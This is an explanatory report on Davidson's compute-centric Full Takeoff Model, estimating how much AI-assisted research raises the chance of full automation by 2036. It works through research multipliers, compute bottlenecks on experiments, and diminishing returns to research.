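# How much AI-assisted research raises the chance of full automation by 2036 in compute-centric models

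## The compute-centric model and its forecasts for 2036

A compute-centric model forecasts AI progress from the amount of computation used to train AI systems, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms. Tom Davidson built one, the Full Takeoff Model, for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and the research institute Epoch AI wrote the code. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson used the model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Unlike its main predecessor, the model includes research feedback, a loop in which AI that can do some of the work of AI research speeds up that research, which brings more capable AI sooner. Measuring the feedback's effect on the chance of full automation by 2036 requires a baseline, and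 Davidson published two.

### Full automation

The full-length *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's work includes cognitive tasks, such as examining a leak and choosing a plan to fix it. The report weights each task by its economic value in 2020, which is the pay people earned while doing it as a share of the pay for all tasks. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

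Performing tasks is a weaker condition than automating them. If AI could perform half of all tasks but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, almost everyone would keep their jobs. Full automation is the point at which AI could readily do 100% of cognitive tasks and enough copies can run to replace the people doing them. For instance, if people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. Requiring enough copies makes little difference to the forecast. The *Monte Carlo analysis* page of the playground, the interactive website that accompanies the model, gives a median date of 2043.2 for AI that can perform every task and 2043.3 for full automation.

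The definition concerns what AI could take over, whether or not anyone has put it to use, and Davidson left delays in deployment out of the model. Most people could therefore still be working in 2036 even if full automation, in this sense, had been reached by then.

### Effective compute and the training requirement

The quantity that drives everything in the model is effective compute:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

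A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on a chip. "Software" here means the efficiency of the training algorithms relative to 2020, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms might be worth ten with 2020 algorithms. The three factors multiply, so if algorithms become twice as efficient, chips give 25% more computation per dollar and spending triples, effective compute rises 7.5-fold.

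The model compares this rising quantity with the training requirement, the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson assumes that some finite amount of computation would have been enough even with the ideas of 2020, if experts had two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run. His central estimate of that amount is 10^36 FLOP. The largest training run he could compare it with used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so better algorithms, better chips and more money together had to close a gap of more than eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

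The range of values around 10^36 comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, also written for Open Philanthropy. Bio Anchors estimated the training requirement partly by comparison with the human brain and evolution. Davidson raised Cotra's figures tenfold because full automation is more demanding than the "transformative AI" she was forecasting. He also cut, from 10% to 4%, the probability that training would need more computation than evolution did.

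As Davidson describes Bio Anchors in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), better algorithms lower the training requirement at a steady exponential rate, while better hardware and larger budgets increase the size of the largest training run. The forecast date is the year when the largest training run meets the requirement. Bio Anchors has no research feedback, because nothing AI does before that year affects either trend. Davidson's two major changes were to replace the steady rates with growth equations in which progress depends on research spending, and to let AI do part of that research before it can do all of it.

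The model multiplies software by hardware, an assumption that a reviewer of the draft disputed in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer pointed to experiments by Droppo and Elibol on two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, roughly as compute to the power 0.18. Between a training run of 10^24 FLOP and one of 10^36, the advantage would grow by a factor of about 150, which a fixed multiplier would miss. This evidence comes from a single change of architecture, but if later advances behave the same way, the model undercounts algorithmic progress and its dates are too late.

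### One time step

The model advances in short time steps. According to Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. These equations calculate output from labour, capital, effective compute and the level of automation. The results determine how much capital, compute and automation the next step starts with.

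The model converts the effective FLOP used in the largest training run into the share of tasks AI can perform. In the best-guess run, a single simulation with every parameter at Davidson's preferred value, 10^32 effective FLOP corresponds to 20% of tasks. The 10,000-fold distance from there to 10^36 is the effective FLOP gap. The model also checks whether there is enough compute to run the necessary copies of the AI, and there usually is. AI then takes over about a fifth of the work in the general economy and a slightly larger share in AI research, and people move at once to the remaining tasks.

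Research input now grows both because people invest more and because AI contributes to the research. Davidson assumes that the world "wakes up" to AI's potential once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. In the model, human labour in software research then grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and in hardware research by 17% instead of 4%. Davidson expresses AI's contribution as a research multiplier. The two effects multiply, so if investment doubles the input to hardware research and automation doubles it again, the total is four times as large.

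More research input improves hardware and software, at rates Davidson estimated from past data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while the same increase for software research yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Developers also spend more on the largest training run, at first by using a larger fraction of the world's chips. That fraction grows about threefold a year until it reaches a cap, after which spending doubles roughly every three years. Multiplying the new levels of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending gives the size of the next largest training run. AI trained at that scale can do more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

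The research feedback causes only part of this acceleration. Investors also put in more money as AI becomes visibly valuable, and automation enlarges the economy that money comes from. A version of the model without the research feedback would still include both effects.

In the playground, users can change the assumptions behind each stage, including the training requirement, the effective FLOP gap, the growth of investment, the returns to research and how much the tasks AI cannot yet do hold up the rest. The site then redraws the graphs and tables. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the probability distributions are in a separate set of reports, so a user who weakens the research feedback sees a single date move. Getting a new probability for 2036 requires rerunning the thousands of simulations with the code in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* repository.

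### The two tables of dates

Those simulations are a Monte Carlo analysis in which Davidson and Epoch ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing the parameters at random between a conservative and an aggressive value, with half the probability on each side of the best guess. Some of the draws were correlated. For example, fast growth of spending in one area tended to come with fast growth in others, and a high training requirement with a wide effective FLOP gap. When a combination implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, which was plainly false at the time, they kept the training requirement and redrew the other parameters.

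Many people in the field thought 10^36 FLOP was too high, so Davidson repeated the exercise with a distribution centred on about 10^31 FLOP, which is 100,000 times lower. Epoch calls this second version "aggressive".

| Share of simulations that have reached full automation | Standard training requirement (median about 10^36 FLOP) | Lower training requirement (median about 10^31 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
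| 1% | 2025.7 | 2024.8 |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
| 99% | 2100 or later | 2100 or later |

The decimals are fractions of a year, so 2029.6 falls in August 2029. In the standard version, 89% of simulations reach full automation before 2100.

Neither table has a row for 2036. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring rows gives a probability of full automation by the start of 2036 of about 29% in the standard version and about 57% with the lower training requirement. Both percentages were calculated for this report from the published dates and are not Davidson's own figures. They are probably a little low, because a straight line ignores the slowing pace at which simulations reach full automation over these years. If the pace falls steadily, the standard figure is between 29%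 and 31%. The other is between 57% and 64%, a wider range because its neighbouring rows differ more.

Changing a single input roughly doubles the probability of full automation by 2036. The amount that the research feedback can add to this probability also differs between the two baselines, because simulations that would reach full automation by 2036 without the feedback are already counted.

### Why the headline dates differ

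Discussions of the model give its forecast for full automation as 2040, 2043, 2044 or 2045. The clearest of these are 2044, when the best-guess run reaches full automation, and 2043, the median of the standard Monte Carlo. They can differ because the median result of thousands of simulations with varied inputs need not match the result of one simulation with middling inputs. The corresponding dates in Bio Anchors are 2050 for the best guess and 2053 for the median. Comparing one model's best guess with the other's median will misstate how far Davidson's changes moved the forecast.

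Davidson also tabulates single runs for two other cases. Full automation comes in 2038 in the easier case, which assumes a training requirement of 10^33 FLOP and a somewhat narrower effective FLOP gap, and in 2050 in the harder case, which assumes 10^39 FLOP and a wider gap. All three of his single runs reach full automation after 2036. The 29% in the standard Monte Carlo comes from simulations with combinations of inputs more favourable to early automation than those in any of these runs.

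Epoch's description of the model gives a Monte Carlo median date of 2045 and a median takeoff length of 3.6 years, measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%. The results page on the same website gives 2043.3 and 2.9 years. The description most likely preserves results from another version of the model. There are other signs of revision. The results page bases the training requirement on 2022 algorithms, while Davidson's report uses 2020 algorithms. The notes to Epoch's code also treat the conservative and aggressive values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, whereas Davidson describes draws that never go beyond those values.

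The most likely explanation for the 2040 date, which people often quote as the playground's best-guess result, involves thinking time. An AI system can often do better on a problem if it runs for longer, for example by producing many answers and submitting the best one. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Developers could therefore reach full automation with a smaller training run by letting the system think for longer. Davidson thought this might lower the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude, and found that including it brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

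Subtracting five years from 2044 gives 2039, close to the quoted 2040. The reviewer of the draft noted that this trade-off was "currently turned off in the model" and urged Davidson to turn it on. If the playground's default settings later included it, that would explain the 2040 date, but this is an inference, and anyone comparing dates from the playground should check the setting first. The standard Monte Carlo already seems to include the trade-off, since Davidson lists it as one reason its median is ten years earlier than that of Bio Anchors.

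These forecasts all date from 2023 and depend on the growth rates for compute and algorithms that Davidson chose then. Faster growth brings the dates forward. Close to a tenth of the simulations with the lower training requirement predicted full automation before December 2026, which did not happen.

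## How automating part of research speeds up the rest

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI speeds up research by doing some of the tasks, which multiplies the world's yearly research input. The size of this research multiplier depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how much work it puts into them, and how much the tasks left to people slow down the rest. Davidson's central assumptions give a multiplier between 1.25 and about 2 when AI does 20% of the tasks, and between 2 and 8 when it does half.

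### The research multiplier

Suppose 100 researchers work on ten equally important tasks, with ten people on each. AI then takes over five of the tasks, and the researchers who did them move to the other five, which now have 20 people each. If AI does at least the work of 20 people on each of its tasks, output doubles on every task, and the team does twice as much research.

The same reasoning works for any share. When AI does a share x of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 1 − x, and research input rises by a factor of at least

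1/(1 − x)

Davidson assumes that AI at least matches people on each task it takes over, because otherwise it would not have automated the task.

AI will probably do far more than keep up. On Davidson's central estimates, the chips available when developers first train AI that can do every cognitive task could run about 10 trillion copies of it, while only tens of thousands of people work on the software of leading AI systems. The *Takeoff speeds report* also assumes that such an AI is 60 times as productive as a human researcher, which comes from multiplying a factor of ten for thinking faster, three for working without sleep or leisure, and two for better motivation.

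A thousandfold increase in one kind of work does not produce a thousandfold increase in research, however. If AI writes all the code but people still choose which experiments to run, the choosing holds up the rest. Davidson represents this with an equation that economists call a CES production function, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

research input = (average over all tasks of [work on the task]^ρ)^(1/ρ)

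The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. At ρ = 1, an hour on any task is as good as an hour on any other. When ρ is below zero, the scarce tasks limit total output, and the limit tightens as ρ falls. The equation is standard in growth economics, and Jones and Tonetti use a version of it to study automation in the US economy.

To find the highest possible multiplier, let AI's work on its tasks grow without limit. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so those tasks drop out of the average. What remains is the share 1 − x that people still do, with 1/(1 − x) times the original work on each task:

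ceiling = [(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

The 1 in the exponent comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks, and the 1/(−ρ) comes from AI doing abundant work on the others. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

| Share of research tasks AI does | Minimum multiplier | Ceiling at ρ = −1 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.5 (Davidson) | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
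|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.95 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |

The ceiling depends heavily on ρ, though the minimum does not, and Davidson describes the evidence for his choice of ρ as only weakly relevant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which presents a more recent model, derives the same ceiling for AI research and uses a figure equivalent to a ρ of about −0.64, close to Davidson's value. This gives an exponent of about 2.6 and ceilings of 1.8, 5.9 and 35 for the three shares.

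Getting close to the ceiling takes a very large amount of AI work. With ρ at −0.5 and AI doing half the tasks, the multiplier is 3.8 if AI does ten times as much work on each of its tasks as people used to do, 6.1 if it does a hundred times as much, and 7.3 if it does a thousand times as much. With 20% of tasks automated, the gains are smaller but take less AI work to reach, and the multiplier is already 1.65 at ten times as much work.

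A shortage of AI labour can also limit the speed-up. Tadepalli shows that if the available chips can supply only as much labour as the human researchers do, the multiplier cannot exceed 2, even if AI can do 90% of the tasks. Spreading the same computation over more tasks leaves less for each. In Davidson's model, such a shortage rarely affects research because so few people work in the field.

### Amdahl's law and the assumptions behind the multiplier

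In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a share x of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/[(1 − x) + x/s]

As s grows without limit, this speedup approaches 1/(1 − x), so Amdahl's upper limit equals Davidson's minimum. Amdahl's law treats a job as a fixed list of steps, so doing more of one step than the job requires gains nothing. This corresponds to the CES equation as ρ approaches negative infinity.

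The multiplier at 50% automation stays at 2 if research resembles such a list, but can climb towards 8 if research tasks can substitute for one another. Some substitution is plausible. A team with unlimited programming labour could write ten versions of an experiment, build better tools for reading the results and try each idea on a small scale first, and so get more from each hour of a senior researcher's judgement. The gain would be much smaller if the team's slowest step were a decision that only one person could make.

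Amdahl's formula also shows how the multiplier can fall below Davidson's minimum. Suppose AI does half the tasks, but checking the results takes people a third of the time those tasks used to take. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1.5, not 2. At 20% automation, the multiplier drops from 1.25 to 1.15. Davidson's definition excludes this case, since people have not handed over a task that they still spend time on. But because of such checking, a list of things AI can do at a research company will overstate x.

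The multiplier also assumes that people who hand a task to AI move immediately to the remaining tasks. Davidson thinks this is reasonable for a coding assistant that takes over one part of a job, but wrong for AI that replaces a whole occupation. He expects the error to be larger in the general economy than in AI research, where he does not expect AI to eliminate a job all at once. If nobody switched tasks, the multiplier's ceiling at 50% automation would be 4 instead of 8, and AI that only matched the old output on its tasks would add nothing.

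Progress may also speed up by less than the increase in research input, because two research teams may make the same discovery, whereas adding a second identical factory doubles output, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Davidson accounts for this duplication by raising research input to a power, with a best guess of about two thirds. A multiplier of 2 then makes progress 1.6 times as fast at first, and a multiplier of 8 makes it four times as fast. These gains are short-term because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

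These objections suggest that the lower half of Davidson's range is more accurate while people still supervise AI closely, but none of them refutes the premise that automating tasks raises total research output.

### Three loops

AI's extra work feeds back into AI progress by way of software research, hardware research and the wider economy.

In software research, better algorithms lead to AI that can do more of the research, and they let the same chips run more copies of AI on the tasks it can already do. This is the quickest of the loops, because developers can run a new algorithm on all their existing chips at once.

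Better chips have the same two effects, but only after manufacturers make them, which may require new equipment or a new factory. The model therefore tracks the world's stock of chips separately from each year's production, and users can add a further delay between designing a chip and starting to make it.

In the economic loop, AI's work outside AI research grows the economy, which increases spending on training runs. Davidson assumes that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds one point to the growth rate of training spending, so if the economy grows by 7% a year instead of 3%, that spending grows four points faster. He considers this cautious because companies would probably direct much of AI's work towards making more chips. This loop is separate from the research feedback because it doesn't involve AI doing AI research.

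In a simplified version of Davidson's model that leaves out bottlenecks between tasks, AI adds more to the growth of software research input than rising human effort does once it has automated about 25% of tasks. Effective compute grows by roughly 100% a year, so automating a share x of tasks adds about x × 100% to the annual growth of research input, while more people and money add 25%. The threshold for hardware research is also about 25%, because human investment grows more slowly there, at 17%, but AI can do only the 70% of the work that does not depend on equipment. For spending on chips, the threshold is about 45%. Bottlenecks raise all three thresholds, and Davidson suggests about 35% as more realistic for software.

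At 20% automation, hiring and investment still contribute more to the growth of research than AI does. But the multiplier depends on the share of research tasks automated, which may be well above the share of tasks automated in the economy. In Davidson's example, AI can do 20% of economic tasks and 40% of research tasks. At 40%, the multiplier is between 1.7 and 4.6.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the responses along it. For example, if 10% more efficient algorithms make AI 5% more capable, and 5% more capable AI speeds up research by 2%, then 10% more efficient algorithms speed up research by 2%. A weak response at any step weakens the whole loop, and critics have looked for one in the inputs that neither people nor AI can supply by thinking.

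### Equipment and experiments

Some research tasks, such as testing materials and new chip designs, require machines. In Davidson's model, physical capital does 30% of the tasks in hardware research and 50% in the general economy. AI cannot take over these tasks, so they limit what even unlimited AI labour could achieve. Davidson's "wild guess" is that, without additional equipment, unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise hardware research about 100-fold and economic output about sixfold.

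The 100-fold limit is generous. If equipment does 30% of the work, the limit corresponds to a ρ of about −0.26 between equipment and thinking, a much looser constraint than the −0.5 he uses between cognitive tasks. The limit also has little effect at 20% or 50% automation, when the multiplier is still below 10.

Software research needs little equipment apart from computers, so the model treats the compute used for experiments as capital. It counts physical compute, not effective compute, so better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers in the model without increasing the number of experiments they can run.

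### The dispute over computation for experiments

Researchers often cannot tell whether a change to a training algorithm will work until they try it, which takes time on chips. If experiments are the slow step, AI that writes code and analyses results more quickly will leave more experiments waiting for chips. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which most of the AI researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so abundant labour would not speed things up enormously.

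Recent experience at Anthropic loosely fits this picture. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that the company's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they would previously have done in two. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) contrasts this doubling with informal staff reports of a twelvefold gain in productivity. A shortage of chips could explain the difference, but so could staff overestimating how much AI helps them.

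Epoch AI expressed the objection with the CES equation, now using labour and computation as the two inputs. It cited Oberfield and Raval's study of US manufacturing, whose result corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 between labour and capital. Davidson examined the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If the two inputs have equal weight, a ρ of −0.4 limits software progress to about six times today's pace without more chips, however many AI researchers work on it. Published estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

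Davidson considers any maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible. Unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of code. A washing-machine factory offers far fewer such opportunities. The economic estimates also describe the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

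Davidson also questions whether computation is the right thing to count. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and better algorithms do not make room for more of those. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world's chips can run has fallen sharply over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is his best argument, because it draws on the history of AI research rather than an analogy with manufacturing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists similar ways around the bottleneck, including methods that depend less on computation and algorithmic advances that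 need no experiments.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to estimate the speedup from AI researchers. Most people expect a company would make much slower progress if its researchers were fewer, less able and far slower, even with the same chips. By the same logic, a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast, should progress much faster than a normal one. The post gives a best guess of about 20 times as fast. The comparison assumes that the gains from adding labour resemble the losses from removing it, and people who believe in bottlenecks reject that assumption.

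Davidson concludes that ρ between labour and computation most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. However, several of his replies concern a world in which AI does all the research. He notes that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and that nobody should extend them to increases of many orders of magnitude. At 20% automation the multiplier is below 2, which is much closer to the range the estimates cover. He also argues that research organisations would adapt to abundant labour within days or weeks, but this requires fast AI managers, and under partial automation humans would still be in charge.

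In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how easily computation and researchers substitute for each other in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Substitution is easy if companies respond to such a price change by shifting heavily towards computation, whereas companies that keep the proportions almost fixed need both.

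Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily labour can replace computation depended on how they counted computation. When they used the total amount available for research, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.61 and means that labour can readily replace computation. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

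The data do not show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always one third of training computation, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the result, which should not have happened if that estimate were correct.

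The table below shows what each position implies for partial automation. It assumes that research labour grows by Davidson's multipliers of 1.25 to 1.95 and 2 to 8, that computation for experiments stays fixed, and that the two inputs have equal weight. The figures are calculated from the equation and do not appear in the sources.

| How labour and computation combine | Pace of software progress at 20% automation | Pace at 50% automation |
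|---|---|---|
| Computation sets no limit | 1.25 to 1.95 | 2 to 8 |
| ρ = 0.61 (all research computation) | 1.12 to 1.45 | 1.5 to 3.9 |
| ρ = 0 (top of Davidson's 2025 range) | 1.12 to 1.40 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| ρ = −0.2 (bottom of his range) | 1.12 to 1.38 | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| ρ = −0.4 (US manufacturing) | 1.12 to 1.37 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| Elasticity of zero (large experiments only) | 1 | 1 |

Except in the last row, the value of ρ makes little difference. Davidson and Epoch AI disagree about whether software progress could eventually become six times or hundreds of times as fast, but their assumptions give almost the same result at 20% automation and similar results at 50%. The weight on computation matters more, and a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts it at about two thirds. With ρ at 0, that weight would reduce the gain to between 1.08 and 1.25 at 20% automation,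 and to between 1.3 and 2 at 50%. The same work proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, which would measure the effect far better than company-wide totals.

In the last row, the software loop would stop during partial automation, but that result relies on the less reliable of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates and is hard to reconcile with a decade in which algorithms improved steadily with fewer large experiments. A more defensible reading is that the need for experiments removes half or more of the added speed. Spending on chips and hardware research also increase the supply of chips, so software research regains part of the lost speed once manufacturers have built the new ones.

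## Why a research speedup fades unless automation keeps rising

In the Full Takeoff Model, any research speedup left after experimental bottlenecks lasts only if AI automates a growing share of research. Each improvement in algorithms or chips makes the next one harder to find, so a single jump in research input produces a burst of fast progress that fades.

### The growth rule

The model uses a rule that economists call semi-endogenous growth. Growth is "endogenous" when research inside the model produces it, and only "semi" because it continues only while research input keeps growing. The *Takeoff speeds report* states the rule with a single parameter, r, the returns to research:

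growth rate of efficiency = r × growth rate of cumulative research input

Cumulative input is all the research that people and AI have ever done in the field. Each time it doubles, efficiency doubles r times. Davidson's value for software is 1.25, so if cumulative input grows by 25% a year, algorithmic efficiency grows by 31% and doubles every 2.2 years. (These rates compound continuously, so 31% comes to about 37% over a full year.)

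Under this rule, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. That is 74% more research when r is 1.25, and about 14% more for hardware, where r is about 5.

Early growth models had no such penalty. They assumed that a 1% improvement always took the same amount of research, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate and a speedup would never fade. The history of computer chips is evidence against this assumption. FLOP per dollar grew by 61% a year between 1970 and 2008 but by only 23% a year in the following decade, even though spending on chip research kept rising. Davidson claims only that the semi-endogenous rule broadly fits the evidence and has no glaring flaws.

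### A one-time doubling of research input

Suppose the yearly input to software research has been growing by 25% a year for a long time. AI then doubles that input overnight, and it keeps growing by 25% a year from its new level.

Before the jump, the stock of past research equals four years of work at the current rate. After it, new work adds to the stock twice as fast, so cumulative input at first grows by 50% a year and software efficiency by about 63%. As these larger contributions accumulate, each year's work adds a smaller proportion to the stock. Eventually the stock is twice as large as it would have been and again grows by 25% a year. The figures below follow from the rule.

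| Years after the doubling | Yearly growth of software efficiency | Efficiency compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 1.0 times |
| 1 | 51% | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 41% | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 36% | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 33% | 2.3 times |
| Long run | 31% | 2.4 times |

The lasting gain is a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. At one doubling every 2.2 years, developers stay about 2.7 years ahead of where they would have been, but the lead stops growing.

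Human effort growing at 25% a year would have doubled the research input in about 2.8 years anyway (the same answer as before, apart from rounding), and AI has brought that doubling forward. The lead doesn't depend on the returns to research, r, because a higher r increases the jump and the speed of ordinary progress in the same proportion. The eventual lead in years is the natural logarithm of the research multiplier, divided by 0.25. This gives a lead of 0.9 to 2.7 years for 20% automation, where the multipliers are 1.25 to 1.95, and 2.8 to 8.3 years for 50% automation, where they are 2 to 8.

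A lead in software brings full automation forward by less than this, since chips and spending also contribute to effective compute. The whole gain from a one-time doubling in software research is a factor of 2.4, or a little under 0.4 orders of magnitude. Davidson estimates that human investment alone would raise the effective compute of the largest training run by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the gain brings full automation forward by roughly nine months.

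### Adding researchers in parallel

Some of the burst arrives more slowly than the table shows, because the table leaves out the model's penalty for duplicated work. This penalty, which economists call "stepping on toes", also reflects that people working at the same time cannot build on results that nobody has yet.

When each year's research input is raised to the power of two thirds, ten people working for ten years contribute more than twice as much as a hundred people working for one year, though both groups put in a hundred years of labour. AI labour tends to arrive all at once, like the hundred people, so it contributes less than the same amount of labour spread over several years.

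The penalty delays the gain from a one-time doubling without shrinking it. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that anyone who assumes a heavier penalty must also assume higher returns on the research left after it, because historical data show how total research input relates to efficiency. The long-run gain is still 2.4 times, but software growth starts at 50% instead of 63%, and after five years efficiency is 1.7 times what it would have been, not 2.0 times. This delay matters for a forecast with a deadline. When Davidson varied the parameters one at a time, the penalty had the third-largest effect on takeoff length, just ahead of software returns.

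### Why the automated share has to rise

If AI keeps doing 20% of research tasks, it can help more each year for a while, because developers run more and better copies of it. At Davidson's central value for how much tasks bottleneck each other, the multiplier rises from 1.25 towards a ceiling of 1.95. Effective compute growing by 100% a year supplies ten times as much AI labour in a little over two years, which raises the multiplier to about 1.65, and the remaining gains are small. Once the multiplier levels off, research input grows only as fast as human effort, and the speedup starts to fade.

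This result depends on bottlenecks as well as diminishing returns. In the simplified model, which has no bottlenecks, AI doing a fixed 20% of tasks would keep research input growing by about 40% a year instead of 25%, for as long as AI labour kept doubling. With bottlenecks, the tasks AI already does matter less as AI labour becomes plentiful, and Davidson notes that automation must spread to other tasks fast enough to compensate.

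To match the contribution of rising human effort, AI has to double the multiplier about every 2.8 years. If AI only keeps up with the people it replaces, each doubling requires halving the share of tasks left to people, so AI's share must rise from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5%. If AI labour is so abundant that the multiplier is at its ceiling, each doubling requires cutting the human share by only about a fifth, so AI's share must rise from 21% to 37% and then to 50%.

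The model meets this condition because larger training runs keep producing AI that can do more tasks. The standard Monte Carlo shows when the acceleration comes. Davidson reports these median doubling times:

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of software efficiency | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
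| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

Rising investment accounts for some of this. Even so, software progress speeds up by only a fifth between ten and five years before full automation, and about sixfold between two years and one year before it. Early automation gives a modest head start, and the large speedup comes when little progress is still needed.

### Where the returns come from

For hardware, Davidson divided the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of cumulative spending on semiconductor research, after inflation.

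| Period | Returns | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

He chose 5.2, the figure for the graphics chips (GPUs) that developers use to train AI. This is between the long-run figure and the lower one for the recent decade, and the model reduces it towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

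Hardware responds slowly to extra research, even though its returns are high. Cumulative hardware spending that grows by 5% a year equals about twenty years of spending at the current rate, compared with four for software, so extra research takes a long time to raise the total noticeably. In Davidson's example, yearly spending on hardware research suddenly starts to grow by 17% instead of 5%, but the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing by more than 10% a year.

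The evidence for software is much thinner. OpenAI found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, so efficiency grew by 52% a year. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures research input using Tamay Besiroglu's counts of people publishing in computer vision, adjusted for salaries, which grew by about 20% a year. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in input gives returns of about 2.5.

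Davidson then halved this to 1.25, following Bio Anchors. Researchers working on ImageNet could quickly test ideas against a known target, and nobody will have that advantage when training a new kind of AI. People also tend to measure progress in the areas where it is fastest. However, some new algorithms save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, which would make the ImageNet figure an underestimate.

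Halving software returns from 2.5 to 1.25 is a judgement, and the 2.5 itself depends heavily on which field's research effort is used. Besiroglu's figures for research effort on language and on graphs grew by 36% and 42% a year. Dividing the same 52% rate of progress by those rates gives returns of 1.4 and 1.2 without any halving, though this pairs progress in one field with effort in another. Davidson's Monte Carlo therefore varies software returns from 0.8 to 5. Using 2.5 instead of 1.25 brings full automation forward by about three years.

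### Other estimates

The same report collects other measurements to estimate software returns at the point when AI first does all the research. Davidson adjusts each one downward, mainly because the easiest gains will already have been made and algorithms will be closer to their limits.

| What the estimate measures | Returns in the raw data | Returns after Davidson's discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed to run image classifiers, 2012–2017 | 2.9 | about 1 |
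| Algorithmic progress in image models | 4 | 1.5 |
| The median algorithm across computer science | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Progress in six areas of computing | about 7 | 2 |

The estimate depends heavily on the discounts and on choices about what to measure. The figure for the median algorithm, for example, assumes problems with a billion data points. With a million, the yearly improvement drops from 25% to 14%, and the estimate falls by almost half.

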